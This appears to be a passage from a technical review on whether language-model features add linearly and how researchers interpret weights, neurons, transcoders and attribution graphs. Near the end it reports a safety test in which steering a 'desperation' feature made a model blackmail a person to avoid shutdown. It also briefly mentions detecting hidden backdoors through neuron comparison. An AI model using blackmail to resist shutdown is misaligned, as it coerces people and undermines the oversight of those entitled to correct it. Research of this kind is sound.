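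The helix breaks intensity as scaling if "intensity" means the size of the number. On the straight part and the circle for T = 10, the number 5 has the coordinates (5, −1, 0). Doubling them gives (10, −2, 0), but the number 10 is at (10, 1, 0). However, 10 is hardly a stronger case of 5; it is a different value of the same feature, just as Tuesday is a different value from Monday. The helix does rule out the idea that a number is only a position along one line, but it leaves addition possible, and there is mild evidence for addition. At the end of the prompt, where the model works out the answer, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the activation well as a sum of helices for a, b and a + b.

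### A shape may not show how the model computes

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps round the circle of months, as one might guess from the circular representations.

Their main evidence comes from interchange interventions. They took the part of the activation that carries the answer to "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months. At layer 18, the model then answered "February" about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. In the other direction, they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14, occasionally answered 114, and never answered with a month. The model also distinguished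 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that layer's MLP block. These neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and they write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The circle of months was present at the word "August", but it didn't reliably appear at the position where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

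This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, because the model can use the circle to identify the month in the question and do the sum elsewhere. But a researcher who saw only the circle would have guessed the wrong algorithm. The finding is also compatible with linearity, since linear probes can read the decimal circles and changing them steers the answer, although Feucht and colleagues had to make the changes ten times their natural size. Adding two angles requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, so the computation is nonlinear, but the representations before and after it can still be linear.

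### More curves in larger models

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) looked for such shapes in several families of models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Dates formed circles, durations formed lines on a logarithmic scale, and seasons formed clusters. The shape also depended on the question. After the same sentences about people's dates, asking who came first produced a circle, while asking who was born in spring produced clusters. Adding noise to the small subspaces that held these shapes made a Llama model less accurate, but adding the same noise to random subspaces of similar size had no detectable effect.

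The method looks for a linear projection that reveals a shape the researcher has proposed. Each success therefore shows that a weighted sum can recover the shape's coordinates, at least roughly. A code that no weighted sum can read would count as a poor fit. In one experiment, where sentences gave both a starting date and a duration, Tiblias and colleagues found a flat sheet with the duration along one axis and the date along the other. Composition as addition would predict this result, but they didn't test it against a non-additive alternative.

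Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give stronger evidence that the curves matter. They fitted curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for days, months, letters and ages. Distances along the curves correlated with differences in the model's outputs at 0.99 for days and above 0.99 for ages, compared with 0.89 and 0.36 for straight-line distances. When they moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the expected answers.

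This need not be a failure of linearity, because a linear circle would also cause trouble. On the toy circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The point halfway between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. If scaling represents intensity, that point represents a very faint day between Tuesday and Wednesday, and an activation like that may never occur in normal use. The experiments show that a straight path is the wrong way to move between two values of a curved feature, but they don't test what happens when two different features occur together.

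### A network that stores position as length

One exception does break a condition. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The networks were gated recurrent units, an older design that reads one token at a time and must store everything in a single vector. The smallest networks gave each token a direction and used the length of its vector to record that token's position in the sequence.

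Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the network stores the second token in a sequence at a tenth of the size of the first. The sequence A, B is then stored as (1, 0.1), and B, A as (0.1, 1). To repeat A, B, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, which is A, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.1), so the next token is B. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

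They tested three accounts of how the networks store a sequence. For each, they edited the network's memory in a way that should replace the stored sequence with a chosen new one if the account were correct, then counted how often the network repeated the new sequence.

| Size of the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
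| Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Length marks position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the account based on length works. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear probe reading every position at once could recover the sequence from the memory of the 64-number network. There is pressure to save space because giving each combination of thirty tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs only 30.

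This code violates intensity as scaling. Multiplying the vector for "A in second place" by ten gives "A in first place", so lengthening the vector changes what it represents. Treating "A in second place" as a separate feature that is only ever on or off avoids the problem only because such a feature has no intensity to scale, and its vector would still point in exactly the same direction as the vector for "A in first place". Addition still holds, at least approximately. The memory is a sum of scaled token vectors, and the successful edits worked by adding the difference between two of them. The code closely resembles the one that packed 3 and 7 into 3.7.

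The implications for language models are less clear. The larger recurrent networks had room for linear codes and learned them. Small networks that had to produce the sequence without seeing their own previous outputs also used linear codes, which suggests that the onion code depends on peeling off tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they track a vast number of features in a fairly small residual stream, but they didn't test this. Transformers also have less need for an onion code, because their attention layers can access earlier tokens, so they don't have to fit a whole sequence into one vector.

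### Is there a clear violation in a large language model?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the studies by Engels, Tiblias, Feucht, Wurgaft, Csordás and their colleagues as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, and concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation, not a universal law. That conclusion is fair if the hypothesis says that every feature is a single direction, because the circles, the helix and the curves refute that claim. But only the recurrent networks clearly break one of Olah's two conditions, and none of these studies shows that composition as addition fails. The results from language models all fit the description in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), where an activation is the sum of one point from each of many nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight rays.

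*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examines how language models represent the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, comes closest to showing that the effects of two features don't simply add in a language model. One curve traced the activations as the mean changed and the standard deviation stayed at 100. Another traced them as the standard deviation changed and the mean stayed at 500. If the two effects simply added, these curves would be enough to predict the activations for any other combination. The predictions didn't match the real activations, possibly because the mean and standard deviation interact.

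This is a good lead but not yet a clear violation, because the experimenters chose the mean and the standard deviation as features, and the model may use others. For example, if it represented the probability of each possible answer, the activation could be a sum of features for those probabilities and still look non-additive in terms of the mean and the standard deviation. The next step would be to propose such features and check whether they predict combinations that weren't used to choose them.

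There is also some direct evidence for addition. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Guo and colleagues, in which embeddings combined attributes such as gender, age and occupation more additively than chance would explain. But embeddings could pass this test and still have many exceptions to addition.

There is very little evidence either way about frontier models. Neither Lee and colleagues nor *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists a clear violation of addition or scaling in one. Most of the experiments used open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even Llama 3.1 70B is well behind today's best systems. Outside researchers usually cannot see those systems' activations. Anthropic has studied some of its own models, and its work on how one of them counts the characters in a line, described in the next section, also found curved features.

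The lack of known violations is less reassuring because researchers haven't used methods that could easily find them. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on tools that can only find linear solutions. With a sparse autoencoder, a feature that doesn't add might end up in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to explain. A more direct test would compare four activations: one with neither feature, one with each feature alone, and one with both. If the changes from introducing each feature alone don't sum to the change from introducing both, addition has failed for that pair, at least until someone finds a better description of the features.

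## What a weight means when features do not add

A weight is only a multiplier, so we can understand it only if we understand the activations it connects. The later neuron in the toy case had incoming weights (3, 2, 0), so it tripled the first entry of the residual stream, but we can't interpret that without knowing what the first entry represents. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the program's variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

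Interpreting the weights is worth the effort because they are a finite description of what a network does on every possible input, and nobody can test all of those inputs. A researcher who could read the weights might find a hidden behaviour without trying the prompt that triggers it.

### From raw weights to virtual weights

Single entries of the residual stream usually have no clear meaning, so researchers translate raw weights into connections between features. Suppose the activation, measured from its baseline, is a sum of feature strengths times directions:

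h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A unit in a later layer (a neuron, or a trained stand-in for one) has incoming weights u. Its input is the dot product u · h, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Because h is a sum, the input is one too:

u · h = x₁(u · W₁) + x₂(u · W₂) + …

Each bracket is a single number that doesn't depend on the input, the virtual weight from that feature to the unit. Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights between whole layers, and this is the same calculation for one feature and one unit. In the toy case, the virtual weights to the later neuron are 3 from "French" and 2 from "legal text". The text was French at strength 1 and legal at strength 2, so both features excite the neuron, with "French" contributing 3 of its input of 7 and "legal text" contributing 4.

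The derivation uses both of Olah's conditions. Composition as addition lets us split the input into one part per feature, and intensity as scaling lets us factor out each feature's strength.

Virtual weights can show what a unit does before anyone runs the model on a text. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) calculated the virtual weight from every token in GPT-2's vocabulary to one unit near the start of the model. The five largest came from "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the unit detects European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

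### When one feature has two weights

Now take the non-additive code from earlier, and suppose that a later unit reads its activation with weights (3, 1):

| Features present | Activation | Input to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0) | 3 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (−1, −1) | −4 |

Adding a raises this unit's input by 3 when b is absent and lowers it by 5 when b is present. So no single number is the weight from a to the unit, and we can't say in general whether a excites or inhibits it. An average doesn't help much. If b is present in half of all texts, the average effect of a is −1, which is wrong whether or not b is present. If b is present in a tenth of them, the average is +2.2, although the network hasn't changed.

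The raw weights are still 3 and 1, and the network has no trouble computing −4. What has gone is the translation into features. We can restore it with an extra term. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the input is exactly

3a + b − 8ab

The −8 is the virtual weight from the corrective feature "a and b", whose vector was (−2, −2). But a full description of n features that are on or off may need a term for every combination, or 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For twenty features, this is more than a million numbers, compared with twenty for an additive code.

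When features vary in strength, the weight becomes a local slope. If the same formula holds for strengths between 0 and 1, a small increase in a changes the unit's input at a rate of 3 − 8b. This rate is 3 when b is absent, 0 when b is 0.375 and −5 when b is at full strength. A researcher who measured the slope on one text would therefore learn little about the slope on other texts.

Arguments about which circuits are possible can also fail when features do not add. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and argued that no unit could detect "the sum is 5" directly from separate features for the two numbers. If each number contributes separately to the unit's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. A unit that is active for both correct sums must therefore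 also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model needs an intermediate step, and they found features that fit this role, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The argument doesn't hold in the non-additive code, where the unit in the table has a positive input when only a or only b is present, but not when both or neither are.

Researchers already have experience with connections that change from one input to the next, because MLP blocks create them even when features add. Suppose one sparse autoencoder finds features before an MLP block and another finds features after it. An earlier feature affects a later one through many neurons, and the input determines which are active. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one text in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment can't show whether English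 surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Dunefsky and colleagues' remedy is a transcoder, a wide network trained to reproduce the MLP block's output with only a few units active at a time. Each unit has fixed incoming weights and a fixed output vector, so a connection between two units in different layers is the first unit's activation times a fixed number. Transcoder features were no less interpretable than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind examination of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from a sparse autoencoder. But the fixed number exists only because the transcoder's output is a sum of fixed vectors, scaled by the units' activations. If features didn't add, the connections between them would vary with the input even where no MLP block lay between them, and a transcoder could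 help only by learning separate units for combinations of features.

### Curved features keep a fixed response

A feature that is curved but additive causes much less trouble. Let γ(θ) be the point on its curve for the value θ, and let x be its strength. Its contribution to a later unit's input is

x · (u · γ(θ))

The virtual weight is now a response curve over the feature's values instead of a single number. If the unit with weights (3, 1) reads the toy circle of days, its response is 3 for Monday at (1, 0), about 0.3 for Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and about −3.1 for Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The response depends only on the day, so the same curve applies in every text, whether it is a French contract or an English email.

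This algebra supports half of Olah's claim in the July 2024 note for Anthropic, that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features "with little change". But researchers also need to find such curves in a real model and work out what the weights do to them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Anthropic researchers, including Olah, tried this on a task that comes up constantly in language model training. Old emails, source code and scanned documents often break lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word, but its input is tokens, which carry no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The researchers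 rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe could read the current character count almost perfectly after the second layer (R² of 0.985), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single "count" direction. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the curve's variation. Ten dictionary features covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two were usually active at once, and their mixture gave the position between them.

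Gurnee and colleagues checked that Haiku uses the curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

The curve is a compromise that keeps the 150 counts distinguishable and their vectors similar in length while using only a few dimensions. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. Placing them all along one direction would require either enormous vectors for high counts or neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them.

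The curve also lets the model compare two counts with a single matrix. Each head in an attention layer scores earlier tokens and takes more information from those with higher scores. To compute a score, the head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query and the earlier token's activation by another to get a key, then takes their dot product, so the two matrices act as one. The line width has its own curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for the same width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of about 0.25 at best (1 means they point the same way). After multiplication by the matrices of what Gurnee and colleagues call a "boundary head", the best cosine is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line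 is nearly full.

These weights have a clear meaning. They turn one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset, just as rotating the toy circle by a seventh of a turn would line up every day with the day after it. The same matrices work for widths across the range, so one explanation covers lines of 60 and 80 characters. They could not detect a near match this way if each count were just a position along one direction, because the dot product would multiply the two numbers and keep growing with either of them instead of peaking when they nearly match.

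A single boundary head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. Each is sensitive to a different part of the range, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining. The heads that count characters work similarly. Each head in the first layer writes roughly along a single direction, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve.

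Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of each quantity, then added the averages in pairs, one for each quantity. A flat boundary separated the pairs where the token fits from those where it doesn't. Applied to real activations, the boundary distinguished places that needed a line break with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is modest evidence for composition as addition, because the researchers placed the boundary using sums of separately measured vectors. The test is coarse because an activation can be far from the predicted sum and still fall on the correct side of the boundary.

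The researchers also used the explanation to predict an error successfully. Some of the heads that normally find the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, Haiku stopped predicting the line break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79, but a few, mainly from code, reduced it sharply. The sequences that most diverted the counting heads' attention tended to reduce the probability most.

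Olah suggested that multidimensional features might make the work easier, and he was partly right. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the same mechanism with dictionary features and virtual weights, but they needed many features and connections to express what one rotation does. They call this extra work a "complexity tax". But they found the curves only because the dictionary features led them there. Their first attempt, which used only probes and interventions, went badly, partly because they were looking for one-dimensional quantities and didn't know to separate line width from character count. It also helped that anyone can measure their variable exactly. For something like a model's opinion of the user, nobody knows in advance what the axis of the curve should be.

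*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models that anyone can download, also found features that each respond most strongly near a particular position in the line. Automatic labels for those features often did not describe their role in counting.

None of this tests what happens when features do not add. The closest hint is that some of Haiku's count features split into versions for different line widths, which might mean the vector for a count depends slightly on the width. Dictionary features also split for other reasons, so this is weak evidence.

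### Circuit tracing makes connections linear for one prompt

Most research on circuits in large models uses attribution graphs, the diagrams from *Circuit Tracing* in which each arrow is a feature's activation times a virtual weight. A transcoder whose features can write to every later layer replaces the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on one prompt and hold fixed its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the stream. They add unexplained "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of the arrows that lead to it.

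Without the correction from fixed values and error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. With the correction, the output matches perfectly, but only for the prompt being analyzed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is accurate near one point and can be badly wrong further away.

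The arrows are linear because of the method, so they are not evidence that the model's features add. Suppose a transcoder has features for a and b but none for their combination, and a and b are both present in the non-additive code. The transcoder outputs (1, 1), the true activation is (−1, −1), and the error node supplies the difference, (−2, −2). For the unit with weights (3, 1), the graph then has arrows of +3 from a, +1 from b and −8 from the error, which add up to the correct total of −4. A reader of the graph would conclude that a excites the unit, but removing a would raise the unit's input from −4 to 1.

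Experiments on the original model would expose this mistake, and Ameisen and colleagues ran many of them. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature from the model. When they changed a feature's activation, the resulting change one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the predicted change, and the errors grew quickly over further layers. Imperfect transcoders and fixed rescaling could account for much of the mismatch. The experiments weren't designed to show whether non-additive features contribute to it.

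Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model chose where to attend. When Haiku had to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, which explains nothing about how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by expanding the attention score. If the activations at the current and earlier tokens are both sums of features, with strengths x and y, the score is the sum over all pairs of features of

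xᵢ yⱼ (Wᵢ · M Wⱼ)

Here M combines the head's query and key matrices, so every pair of features has one fixed weight. In the history question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The model's answer changed when the researchers weakened that feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one.

This method assumes that the activation at each of the two tokens is a sum of its features. If either isn't, the weight for a pair of features will vary with which other features are present. The method has a drawback even when features do add. To track which heads carry which information, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. This makes connections through MLP blocks nonlinear, and the researchers warn that the results may apply only to the prompt under study.

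### Why weights are hard to read even when features add

Transcoders also provide weights that don't depend on any prompt, but so far these have been useful mainly in narrow areas. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between those features made sense. For example, features for producing a number ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside such a narrow domain, the connections were much harder to interpret. Many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game came from features with no obvious relation to games.

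The main reason is interference. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a unit that reads one feature's direction also has virtual weights from the other four, only because their directions overlap. With millions of features in the residual stream, almost every feature has some connection to almost every later unit. Many of these connections never matter because the two features are never active together, but we can't tell which from the weights alone.

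In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem. They think it may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole. They trained two small networks on the same task from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't separate them.

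In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In this model, a virtual weight connects each input token directly to each possible next token. The largest weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, whose identity is certain, and the path between them is linear, so neither a faulty dictionary nor a nonlinear code can explain the weight.

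Writing out every virtual weight expanded the model to about 331 million numbers. Turner and colleagues could delete the 70 per cent that affected the output least and raise the model's average prediction error by only 0.01, from about 3.3, but around 100 million weights remained. In a random sample, roughly half the weights helped the predictions at least slightly on average, so any filter that leaves a short list will probably lose something useful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a simpler description.

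Measuring each weight's effect this way is far too expensive for a large model. A cheaper substitute, which Ameisen and colleagues call target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies the virtual weight V from a source feature s to a target feature t by a statistic from real text:

TWERA = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations. If the features are never active together, the result is zero, which removes many interference weights. It can also remove important connections, since a source that always suppresses its target is never active together with it. The result also depends on the choice of texts as well as on the network.

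In practice, researchers have already given up some of what fixed weights were supposed to provide. Current work on large models mostly explains one prompt at a time and checks the explanation by experiment, so Olah's "back to the drawing board" sounds a little less dramatic for that work. A failure of addition would still do more damage than interference does, because there would be no useful fixed numbers to find. Interference hides them among useless ones, and better filters or better features might separate the two.

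### Predicting which features steer

We can test whether these weights are informative by using them to predict the results of interventions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports a small test by Goel, Kauvar and Turner. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked almost identical. Both were active on texts about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

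The downstream features with the highest TWERA scores explained the difference. For the first feature, these were about naming colours, and included one for saying the word "green". For the second, they were about the hexadecimal codes web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

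A more general test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates and was scored by the position of the correct one, where 0 means always first and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes directly improved the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

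The same approach helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

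Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score was much closer to chance than to perfect. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights. TWERA combines virtual weights with statistics about which features are active together, and those statistics might have been enough to pick out some of the relevant downstream features. A ranking based on the statistics alone would help to separate their contribution from that of the weights.

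## Ways to interpret weights without assuming linear features

Virtual weights connect features, so they have fixed values only if features add. But a network also has parts that exist before anyone decides what its features are. Researchers can read the connections between those parts directly, or split the weights themselves into simpler pieces. A more drastic option is to change the network's layers to make the weights easier to read.

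### Connections between neurons

Every neuron writes along one fixed vector, so the virtual weight between an earlier neuron with output vector w and a later one with incoming weights u is u · w. Apart from the rescaling before each layer, the architecture makes this number the same for every input, whether the network's features are linear, curved or non-additive.

In the earlier non-additive code, a alone gives (1, 0), b alone gives (0, 1) and both give (−1, −1). Three ReLU neurons could produce this code. The first has activation 1 when a is present and output vector (1, 0). The second does the same for b, with output vector (0, 1). The third computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both are present, and has output vector (−2, −2). The later unit with incoming weights (3, 1) then has effective weights of 3, 1 and −8 from these neurons, which are the coefficients in 3a + b − 8ab.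 Previously, we could get these coefficients only by adding a corrective feature. Here the third neuron makes the correction, and a researcher can find it and delete it to test its effect.

Most recent models use gated neurons, which complicate this a little. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. An earlier neuron therefore has two fixed connections to a later one, and the effect of each depends on the current value of the other factor. The activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron adds its output vector backwards, so researchers often interpret the two signs, or "poles", separately.

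This approach assumes that single neurons are sensible units to describe, instead of assuming linear features. The architecture guarantees that the connections between neurons exist, but the neurons themselves may not mean anything.

### The case for reading neurons

For several years most researchers thought neurons weren't good units for interpreting a network, perhaps partly because of an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared sparse autoencoders with the entries of an MLP block's output, which have no reason to be meaningful, instead of with the activations of the neurons inside the block.

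They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that need a singular or plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each unit's influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units, and replaced the rest with their average activations. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better scoring method, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

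Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital.

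But starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover 80 per cent of the preference for the right verb. They computed these connections while holding the attention patterns, rescaling and gates fixed for each prompt. So although the weights between neurons are the same for every prompt, the best neuron circuits still explain one prompt at a time, like the attribution graphs in the previous section.

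Two pieces of work from Goodfire made the broader claim that neurons in general are readable. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have started with a single job and taken on related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90 per cent figure depends on where one stops counting weak activations and what counts as one job.

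The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. That left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts active, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

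AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage from deleting a neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Random text is an easy comparison for the judge, but the other two results would be hard to get with a vague description.

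*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, looks at what neurons output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated functions, but its output is "John" in both cases. Across the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

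They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Interpreting a connection between distant layers depends on this, because we can learn little about meaning from u · w if w means something different at the later neuron's layer.

Reading neurons already has some practical uses. In their companion study of safety applications, Shone and Dunlap used the weights to find behaviours such as hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, by comparing the models' neurons with those of the originals.

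### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result from Goodfire comes from one model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. In models without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

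Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent.

These results are compatible with the claim that single neurons are readable, since a model could have 286,000 active neurons that each have one clear function. But the results make it harder to turn a list of readable neurons into an explanation, especially if neurons have to be read in combination. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 neurons, and about 41 billion among 286,000.

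### Readable neurons can form an unreadable combination

A nonlinear code could hide in those combinations. Suppose one neuron is active for French text and another for legal text, and that the model never sees French legal text. The network could then use the unused pattern, both neurons active together, to represent poetry. If poetry accounts for 2 per cent of each neuron's activations, a researcher would reasonably describe the neurons as "French" and "legal", with a small remainder to look into later. But a later neuron that computes

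ReLU(French + legal − 1)

is active only for poetry. Both connections are fixed at 1 and both labels are 98 per cent correct, yet someone reading the weights would conclude that the later neuron detects French legal text.

An earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes composition from superposition. In composition, active neurons keep their own meanings, so a neuron for French and a neuron for legal text would together mean French legal text. In superposition, the network reuses the same neurons in a different pattern to represent something else. Both are distributed codes, but later layers can compute different things from them with a weighted sum.

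The evidence for readable neurons only partly addresses this problem. Tigges and colleagues recognise that the meaningful units could have been groups of neurons, directions or curved shapes. They tested this by deleting weak activations. The test shows that a few strongly active neurons account for most of the effect, but those neurons could still act jointly. More relevantly, they also grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them, and found that most neurons have one role or one that clearly dominates. This grouping can reveal rare roles, such as a response to tornadoes in a neuron that usually responds to Colorado, so it might also reveal poetry, though this is less likely if poetry is rare enough to be missing from the sample.

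Some direct evidence suggests that networks don't often reuse neurons this way. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In the arbitrary code above, the neurons that encode poetry would have no other connection to it. Cammarata also re-examined an InceptionV1 circuit that the field had treated as a standard example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neuron takes that combination as input, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

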